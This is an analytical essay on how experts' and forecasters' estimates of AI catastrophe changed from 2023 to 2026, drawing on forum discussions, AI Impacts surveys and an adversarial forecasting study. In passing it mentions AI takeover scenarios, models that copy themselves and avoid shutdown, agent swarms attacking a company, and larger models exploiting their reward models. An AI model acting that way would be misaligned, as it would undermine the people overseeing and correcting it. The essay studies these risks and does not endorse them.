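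His only technical reason was some progress in interpretability and alignment. One example he mentioned was the "cheese vector", a pattern of activity inside a maze-solving network. When researchers subtracted it, the network stopped heading for the cheese it had learned to find. He also mentioned research on identifying what a language model represents as true without relying on its answers. He didn't think such results came close to solving the problem, but they made him more hopeful that researchers were not looking in entirely the wrong places.

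There had also been bad news, but it gave Kokotajlo no reason to change his estimate. Many people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through many steps by itself, and Google DeepMind had apparently begun an enormous AGI project. Kokotajlo had always expected the other big companies to start racing, and the new models were "pretty much exactly on trend" for his 2021 story.

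He summed up the change by comparing three futures he had thought possible. He thought events were on the way to ruling out one bad future, in which the companies would close ranks and insist that AI was safe, and governments would believe them until it was too late. The bad future he thought most likely remained possible. In that one, governments regulate, but the rules buy no significant time, because companies water them down or because fear of losing a race with China makes everyone back off. A good future, in which regulation holds off the dangerous kinds of AI for years while alignment research catches up, had become somewhat more likely, but he still thought the default path led to doom.

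He explains the fall in his estimate more clearly than most others in the record do. He attributes nearly all of it to the governance response, a little to alignment, and none to timelines. However, the direction of the change is self-reported, and he said the estimate was unstable.

### A better year than expected, and a higher estimate

The commenter who replied also thought things were going better than their median prediction, but had "paradoxically" been feeling more pessimistic, and on reflection decided that their p(doom) had risen. Much of their hope had rested on two very good futures. In one, AI progress would hit a wall before reaching human level. In the other, humanity would handle the risk especially competently. By this stage, leading laboratories would be talking clearly about existential risk and making serious efforts to avoid a race, and the public would be discussing fully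 worked-out regulation. Many people would also be taking seriously the less obvious dangers Christiano had listed, which don't involve a takeover. Neither future seemed possible any more, and this outweighed the loss of the especially bad futures.

Kokotajlo answered that this made sense. He had "basically decided by 2021" that both of those good futures were very unlikely.

That reply explains most of the disagreement. Suppose three people sort the possible futures into best, middling and worst, and agree on the chance of doom in each group, say 5% in the best, 60% in the middling and 95% in the worst (the numbers are invented). They differ only in how likely they think each group is. Then a year of events rules out both the best and the worst.

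| | Best futures | Middling futures | Worst futures | Doom before | Doom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected little from the start | 5% | 55% | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| Had counted on the best futures | 40% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 60% |
| In between | 14% | 64% | 22% | 60% | 60% |

All three saw the same events, agreed on what they meant and ended at 60%. One person's estimate fell by 11 points, another's rose by 18, and the third's didn't change, although the year had ruled out more than a third of what they had thought possible.

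Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on how likely the best and worst futures had been before they were ruled out. Relative to 60%, each percentage point of probability on the best futures had lowered the total by 0.55 points (60 minus 5, over 100), and each point on the worst had raised it by 0.35 (95 minus 60, over 100). So the estimate falls only if the worst futures had been more than 55/35, or about 1.6, times as likely as the best ones. Kokotajlo had given the best futures very little probability, so ruling them out barely raised his estimate.

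The table also shows that people can move closer to agreement when some raise their estimates and others lower them. These people started 29 points apart and finished together, but a reader who knew only the direction of each change would probably think they had moved further apart.

The commenter's paradox, that a year can go better than the median forecast and still raise the estimated chance of doom, has a similar explanation. Suppose someone thinks ten versions of the year are equally likely. Ranked from best to worst, they would leave the chance of doom at 5, 5, 10, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%. The estimate at the start of the year must be the average, 54.5%. If the fourth-best version happens, the year has gone better than the median, but the estimate rises to 60%. The median depends only on the ranking, whereas the starting estimate also depends on how low the chance of doom would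 be after the three best years.

So when someone says that events have gone better than expected, we can't tell whether their probability of catastrophe fell. Yudkowsky, for example, remarked that the public reacted more sensibly than he had expected. That is good news about one factor, but his overall probability could have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

### Shorter timelines, and estimates that went both ways

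In another LessWrong discussion that spring, a user complained of feeling "very much as if I'm in a cult". Many people were raising their estimates because language models had shortened their timelines, but nobody seemed to be asking what it meant that these models were so unlike the AI people had feared. The user thought that a language model would find it harder to improve itself explosively, that such models tend to fall back on ordinary human wisdom, and that the agents being built from them couldn't think in private. The user asked whether a disorganised species that had to stumble into some kind of AI could find a safer one.

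One person who replied accepted much of this. Their timelines had shortened, but their p(doom) had gone down, because it now seemed more likely that machines would work out "what we mean by 'good'" before they had enough general agency to deceive people seriously or escape from a laboratory. This person still felt more urgency than before and was considering retraining. In the three-factor split, the probability of arrival rose and the probability of misalignment fell by more. The argument depends on the order in which abilities appear, and Leike had made a similar one in December 2022.

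Someone else had moved the other way after watching the same products. They had been somewhat sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. They had also assumed that giving an AI agency would take elaborate engineering, and that running an advanced model would need huge central computers. But AutoGPT appeared almost immediately, and models turned out to be cheap enough for nearly anyone to run. They saw ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, as "overwhelming empirical evidence" for the thesis. They were also disappointed that people had gone straight from dismissing AI doom as science fiction to dismissing it as unrealistic.

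ChaosGPT is better evidence of what users will ask for than of what training produces. It pursued a terrible goal because a person typed one in, so it is relevant to misuse and to how widely available capable models are. It doesn't show whether a model that developers train to be helpful will secretly have a different goal. Anyone who had accepted the orthogonality thesis for years learned nothing new from seeing an AI with a bad goal.

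One participant rejected the original complaint but agreed that a system that learns to predict the world before becoming an agent is safer than one trained on video games until it can play "Real Life". They still thought things would probably not be fine. Another had made their main update in 2019, after GPT-2, when they decided that a language model could perform many kinds of thinking, and GPT-4 had mostly confirmed that view. A third had expected takeoff around 2045, when computing power matching the brain's would become cheap, but now gave it a significant probability of happening within the decade.

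One reader pointed out that someone who raises their estimate every time people react foolishly to AI may be counting the same evidence repeatedly. Another asked the user who started the discussion what they had predicted, since many people had expected the final, dangerous system to work in some other way while allowing that the path to it could well be strange.

In an end-of-year discussion of the same subject on the EA Forum, the anonymous commenter whose estimate fell from around 30% to around 25% said their timelines hadn't changed. The only ability of GPT-4 that surprised them was that it could handle images as well as text. They called the governments' awakening a double surprise, because the model had clearly startled officials but not the commenter. They were less worried about misalignment in the next five years and more worried about misuse. They reasoned that language models did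 not seem to act as agents by default but people could induce them to, so deploying the next models was more dangerous than training them.

A fall from 30% to 25% divides the odds by only about 1.3, far less than the variation Christiano described in his own estimates. The commenter's stated reason, which was governance, as with Kokotajlo, is more informative than the number. The commenter was about to join the British government's AI Safety Institute. That move may have made official action look more promising, or the commenter may have made it because they already believed official action was promising.

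Another contributor to the thread had also lowered their estimate because discussing the danger had become respectable, but only moderately, since shorter timelines pushed it back up. This person had become much more optimistic that RLHF could make AI behave reasonably in normal situations. A later comment in the thread quoted Sherjil Ozair, a former DeepMind employee who had worked on an AI assistant, as saying that larger models exploit their reward model more, so developers have to keep collecting human preferences and retraining it. If so, ChatGPT's good behavior came partly from a lot of work that outsiders didn't see, and that work might grow with the model.

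### Mowshowitz's year-end question

At the start of 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz asked people online whether their p(doom) had gone up or down in the past year. In *AI #45* (2024), an issue of his newsletter, he reported about as many rises as falls, with strong opinions on both sides, and concluded that people's calibration had been excellent.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't require a crowd's changes to cancel out, because everyone in it lived through the same 2023. If they had all started with the same well-calibrated forecast, they should all have moved in the same direction. An even split shows that they had expected different things. The split also reflects only how many people moved each way, not how far, so fifty people who fell by 2 points and fifty who rose by 20 would look balanced. And the sample consisted of whoever saw the question and chose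 to answer.

The answers that Mowshowitz quotes are more useful than the tally. Vitalik Buterin lowered his estimate slightly because he had halved his probability that superintelligence would arrive before 2030. Progress had seemed slower in 2023 than in 2022, and language models showed signs of possible fundamental limits.

A forecaster can halve the probability of early superintelligence and still lower the probability of catastrophe only slightly. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if it does and 10% otherwise. The total is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 10% = 13%. If the chance of early arrival halves, the total becomes 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 10% = 11.5%. The drop is small because the probability removed from early arrival moves to later years, when the chance of catastrophe is still 10%.

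A user called Roko replied that more money was flowing into AI, which partly made up for the limits of the models. Buterin agreed, but didn't think the increase was larger than he had predicted at the start of the year. He treated the investment as bad news he had already allowed for, as Kokotajlo had treated Google DeepMind's project.

Alyssa Vance's estimate also fell, mostly because the public, government agencies, laboratories and people like Hinton responded much faster than expected. This was also Kokotajlo's reason, but it is unrelated to Buterin's.

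Mowshowitz lowered his own estimate because of both the public response to AI and the pace of progress, though with reservations. Public debate and official reactions had gone far better than he expected from the time he began writing about AI until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. After that he thought matters had become substantially worse, though he believed the damage had peaked. Progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been faster than he expected, but progress since GPT-4 had been considerably slower than he expected when it came out. "One must always measure compared to expectations", he wrote. Because he judged the two periods from different starting points, someone with exactly his experience could have reported a higher estimate in March and a lower one in December.

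His correspondents disagreed about what the normal expectation had been. In December 2022, Matt Parlmer had asked people who worked on or near the models at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for testable predictions of what models would do in six months and in a year. He found that all of them had overestimated the pace by a lot. Kokotajlo, who worked at one of those companies, had found capabilities right on trend in the spring. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Kokotajlo was writing soon after GPT-4's release, before the quieter months.

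Mowshowitz counted as many rises as falls, but none of the answers he quotes is identified as a rise. The people whose estimates rose may have shared some reasons with the forum users who had become more worried in the spring, including cheap models, agents that were easy to build and the loss of the best futures.

The slowdown that reassured Buterin did not last. Kokotajlo testified in September 2026 that AI systems write almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A forecaster who lowered an estimate in 2023 because language models seemed to be reaching their limits would have had to raise it again.

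### What listeners heard Nick Bostrom say

Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is used in many of these estimates, published a book in 2024 about what life might be like if AI goes well. LessWrong readers discussing the book disagreed about whether his interviews showed that he had become more hopeful.

One reader remembered Bostrom putting the risk of doom below 50% in a lecture about nine years earlier, and another thought his figure in 2014 had been below 20%. The first reader had heard Bostrom say in a recent interview that it was good that the risks were getting more attention, that they still got slightly too little, and that he now feared an overshoot in which humanity never built AGI. The reader inferred that Bostrom must think the danger smaller than before.

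Another listener to Bostrom's conversation with the podcaster Liv Boeree heard the opposite, and paraphrased him as saying that his estimate had gone up, at least when the question included dangers beyond AI. The listener connected the rise with Bostrom's argument that some future technology might make the destruction of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed quite differently. On AI itself, the listener heard him say that his timelines had narrowed towards the shorter end, that slow and medium-speed takeoffs had become more credible relative to fast ones, and that he wouldn't overstate any of this.

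Neither account clearly shows whether Bostrom's estimate of AI catastrophe rose or fell. The reported rise covers a broader question, and the remarks about AI point both ways, since earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare while a slower takeoff gives people more chances to notice trouble and react. The inference from his fear of overshooting is weaker still, because a person can think that AI is as dangerous as ever and also that never building it would be a great loss. The second listener also reported a simpler explanation for the change of emphasis. Bostrom had always written about both good and bad futures, but in the past had thought it more pressing to warn people about the pitfalls.

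### Did Kokotajlo's hope about governance survive?

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely about the industry. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that he saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

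Compared with the "something like 80%" he gave in the spring of 2023, this figure looks like the fall he had described under Christiano's post. But the odds went from 4 to 1 down to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 1.7, which is too small to distinguish from day-to-day variation, and he hadn't defined doom the first time. A fall is still a little surprising, because OpenAI's willingness to talk about the danger had been one of his reasons for becoming less worried in 2023, and by 2024 he no longer trusted OpenAI. Perhaps his other reasons made up for that, or he had never put much weight on what the company said.

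He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from 2025 to AGI in 2027 and has two endings. In "Race", development continues at full speed and ends in an AI takeover by 2030. In "Slowdown", people slow development in time to prevent a takeover.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the reviewer called the forecast really impressive and agreed with its emphasis on AI that improves AI, rather than on questions such as whether a model tells better jokes than a person. But the reviewer considered "Race" the only realistic path in it and thought that "Slowdown", the ending readers could take as hopeful, needed "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo had said in 2023 that this kind of good future was becoming more likely. Two years later, it seemed barely possible to MIRI.

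Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to superintelligence and plan to get there by automating AI research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. When he wrote his 2021 story, he had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Automating AI research and reaching AGI are different events, so the two forecasts don't document a revision, but their dates are close enough to suggest that his timelines have moved much less than other people's.

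The time left before his median date has shrunk far more than the date itself has moved. In 2023, when he was hoping for regulation that would hold off dangerous AI for years, the date was perhaps six years away. In September 2026 it was a little over two years away. If a serious law takes three years to pass and put into effect, even a forecaster whose timelines never changed would have to lower the probability of regulation arriving in time with each year that passed without it.

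He also described a problem for the plan behind his old work, in which tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger a halt. The tests can do this only while people understand the results well enough to act on them. Kokotajlo compared people today to managers with AI employees. Once companies automate research, he said, people would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on explanations that the AIs write while everything speeds up. He expected swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm of about a thousand that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

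Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated "Plan A", a proposal to slow AI development that is associated with the AI Futures Project. One asked what would go wrong if progress turned out to be slow anyway, since the best preparations for superintelligence may differ from those for an ordinary technology. Another objected that a slowdown would delay useful inventions and leave problems such as falling fertility and weak productivity unaddressed. Someone replied that, even without an AI takeover, people could gradually lose their influence or a few could gain extreme power.

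In 2023 Kokotajlo thought a good future would require governments to act well, and that such a future was becoming more likely because powerful people had begun to listen. In 2026 senators were listening to him in person, but AI companies were still racing. This situation is closer to the bad future he had called most likely, in which governments respond but gain no significant time.

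## Surveys and forecasting studies: what moved in groups

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Hinton all volunteered their numbers, so their changes of mind may not be typical even of people in their own field. Surveys can track changes across a large group by asking the same question more than once. AI Impacts, the research group behind the "median machine learning researcher" on Alexander's list, ran one survey a few months before ChatGPT's release and another seven months after GPT-4's.

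### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran the first round from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and that 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. The second round ran from 11 to 24 October 2023, closing a week before the Bletchley summit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from people who had published in six venues, a response rate of 15%.

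The main extinction question is how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. A third, new in 2023, adds a time limit of 100 years. Each respondent saw one of the three, chosen at random. All respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

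| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) |
| The same, through failure to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | new in 2023 | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | median 5%, mean 14% (559) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704) |
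| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |

On the question that AI Impacts asked in both years, the mean rose by half a point and the median stayed at 5%. The 14.4% in the third row comes from a different question, so it is not the 2023 counterpart of the 15.7% in the first row, and the difference between them does not show a fall.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

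This is the cleanest evidence that timelines and risk estimates can change separately, because both rounds used the same wording and nearly every event of 2023 happened between them. Other answers also barely changed. When AI Impacts described the alignment problem and asked how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, 57% of respondents chose "harder" or "much harder" in both years. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority went from 69% to 70%. As a group, machine learning researchers changed their minds about when powerful AI would arrive, but hardly at all about how hard it would be to align or how likely it was to end in disaster.

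The main extinction question has no deadline, however, so shorter timelines could raise the answer only by leaving less time to prepare. Kokotajlo gave that worry great weight. The typical respondent in 2023 either did not share it or had seen enough good news to offset it. AI Impacts did not ask a question with a 2040 deadline, which would have tested the link between timelines and risk much better.

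### What a steady 5% can hide

Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median is slow to move. On the "extremely bad" question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth, including the median respondent, gave at least 5% but less than 10%. The median would have reached 10% only if half of respondents had answered 10% or more, and in 2022 48% did. If two more people in every hundred had answered 10% in 2022, that year's median would have been 10%, and the fall to 5% in 2023 could have been reported as researchers halving their estimate.

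Although the median did not change, the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% fell by ten points, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. With samples of 559 and 2,704 people, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop may not mean that researchers were reassured in 2023, since the mean had also been 9% in 2016. The 2022 group may have been unusually worried.

The 2022 sample was too small to show a modest change on the extinction question. Only 149 people answered it, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The mean rose by half a point, with a margin of error of about four points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 4.

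The two rounds also reached different people. The later round covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Still, comparing two different groups can't show how many individuals changed their minds. If a third of researchers had become much more worried and another third much less, the totals could look the same. Mowshowitz's informal poll at the end of 2023, which found about as many rises as falls, would fit that pattern. In 2022 AI Impacts recontacted people from earlier surveys to compare the same researchers over time, but its summary gives no results for them.

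A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, since researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who said they had given the subject little or no thought, and so had little reason to take part out of concern, also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%, but a weaker one to the possibility that bored or dismissive researchers stayed away. A bias that was the same in both rounds would not affect the change between them, so nonresponse would distort that change only if the publicity of 2023 altered who replied.

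Wording made more difference than the year did. Extinction from a failure to control AI is only one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet respondents gave it a median of 10% and extinction from AI in general 5%. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, but the same gap appeared in 2023 with far more respondents, which makes noise less likely. The more vivid description of the disaster probably drew higher numbers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who gave a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome. That survey had changed the questions and the definition of human-level AI, so its lower figure may not reflect a real dip between the 5% medians of 2016 and 2022.

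Finally, the respondents are not the people whose revisions drew attention in 2023. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried or worried people think about it more.

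### Repeats since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. The results would show whether the 5% figure held after another year of progress and whether the date moved again. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not seem to have published them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 5% a little over two years earlier. The organisers name four likely reasons for the gap: people who go to an event about AI risk tend to be worried already, the question had an added remark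 about "unimpeded" development, it offered bands of probability instead of a blank space, and AI had progressed since 2023. The data are not enough to separate the effects of these four factors.

Another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), examined why estimates range from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This suggests one way a large group could stay at 5% through an eventful year, since people who have never encountered the arguments for catastrophe have no particular reason to connect GPT-4 with them.

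No one appears to have polled safety researchers as a group with the same question before and after 2023. The closest substitute is a study of 22 people, half of whom were worried about AI. Its advantage over the large surveys is that the same people answered at the beginning and at the end.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants could earn rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

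Critics of the tournament, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI. So the institute ran another study with fewer people and far more time. It released the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, found largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded the study.

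For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start and end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
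|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) defined existential catastrophe unusually strictly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count. Commenting on the study, Ryan Greenblatt, who otherwise agrees with the concerned group, objected that he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The 20% is therefore not comparable with Christiano's 22% for takeover.

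Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all six moving down would have been 1 in 64. Three cited the response of governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30% because of the shift in public opinion and the extinction statement that leading figures had just signed. Another lowered their estimate from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third moved from 21% to 18% after deciding that Europe and the United States would probably pass some useful regulation. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

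None of the five who gave reasons mentioned timelines or the good behaviour of chatbots. Kokotajlo gave the same reason as they did for lowering his own estimate in the same weeks. In the surveys, by contrast, the forecast date changed but the estimated risk did not. But the sample is small, the most worried people may have influenced one another on the forum, and the fall in the median from 25% to 20% lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

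Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Eight weeks of argument did not bring the two groups' estimates together. The gap between them narrowed modestly, mostly because of the news.

### Which questions would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. Together they came up with about 250 ideas, and participants forecast the most promising. For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer were yes. The researchers then calculated the estimate for a no using conservation of expected evidence.

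They scored each question by how far its answers would move someone's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer was. A question could score badly even if a yes would change the estimate a lot, because a yes might be almost impossible. For a concerned person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, a good question might have a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by those chances, the two new estimates average to 25%, as they should.

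The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The first figure is the probability that the answer is yes, and the next two are the probabilities of catastrophe if it is yes and if it is no.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance, yes, no | Sceptics: chance, yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 25%, 23% | 1%, 1%, 0.10% |
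| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 6%, 32% | 3%, 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30%, 28%, 17% | 5%, 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 40%, 19% | 2%, 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Alignment is solved | 5%, 2%, 24% | 5%, 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Technologies able to cause extinction are expected | 40%, 25%, 25% | 20%, 0.75%, 0.19% |
| Governments require tests of AI models | 80%, 21%, 21% | 10%, 0.10%, 0.10% |
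| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20%, 24% | 20%, 0.12%, 0.10% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment and war. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, because theoretical arguments alone did not move them. The question in the first row was the best one for bringing the two sides together, and a yes would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. This is partly because sceptics gave a yes only a 1% chance, and partly because ten times a tiny estimate is still small. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% also can't coherently give more than a 10% chance that it will ever exceed 1%.

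Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. Faster economic growth before 2030 would not change the typical estimate in either group, nor would a law requiring tests of AI models, which the concerned group thought 80% likely. Both groups also forecast that their estimates would change little if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem by the 2030 deadline. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

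Within two months, the concerned participants gave opposite answers about how a series of worsening AI accidents would change their estimate. In a ten-minute forecast, they said the accidents would raise it from about 23% to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed question about the same thing, the median answer was that the accidents would lower it to 17%. An accident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it also frightens governments into acting. A reader who sees that someone's estimate moved after an incident therefore can't infer which effect that person had in mind.

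Each group would also learn a lot from hearing that its own trusted people had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because those people would have to have seen something surprising.

### Where the rest of the gap comes from

The answer to the best question that the two sides could find accounts for only about 5% of the gap between them, leaving about 95% unexplained. Combinations of several answers might explain more, but the researchers did not ask about them. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they did not understand each other. In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

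The two groups also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive, so that doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its figure gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned. The whole difference, a factor of about 170, comes from their views of what would happen after such AI arrives.

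The concerned participants and the sceptics agreed about when AI would match human thinking. They disagreed about how quickly it would then become far better than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. "Timelines" can refer to either event, so the word can hide this disagreement.

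The two groups disagreed much less when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and also included cases in which AI halves the population or leaves people miserable. The concerned group put the total probability of these outcomes at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it shows that some sceptics see a real chance of disaster. One sceptic in the study said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

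The remaining disagreement seemed to come from a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also trusted arguments with many steps, while the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record. A new chatbot is unlikely to change either outlook, which may be why so few people switched sides in 2023.

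### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The two careful groups' estimates differ by a factor of 170, which might seem a good reason to ignore both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising inflated claims about AI, reach a similar conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They also point out that governments have to set priorities, and spend little time on risks such as alien invasion, so they need some way to judge how seriously to take AI.

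The two main ways to justify a probability are to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, and to calculate from physics, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and no physical theory predicts what companies, governments and future machines will do, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement, and that such forecasts of rare, distant or unique events should not influence policy. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible.

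Some of the strongest evidence for their view comes from the forecasters. In one of the institute's experiments, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Rosenberg and colleagues also concede that most research on forecasting skill covers at most the next two years. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

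Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that every policy already rests on a guess about the future, so officials who ignore the forecasts of thousands of researchers will act on their own unstated guesses instead.

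Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who state probabilities can be held to account, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. She sees the numbers as an addition to scenario planning and other methods, not a replacement for them. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both of the institute's studies, adds that published estimates give people something definite to disagree with. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse, as the two had suggested.

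Near-term forecasts can already be checked, and all three groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100% on that year's contest. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in less than three. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on the Olympiad, which is slight evidence in their favour.

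It is much harder to say what that means for the same two groups' extinction probabilities of 3% and 0.38%. Both sides in the later study thought progress in mathematics had little bearing on the risk, so being wrong about its speed does not show that either was wrong about the danger. Most of the study's cruxes resolve in 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on them should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.
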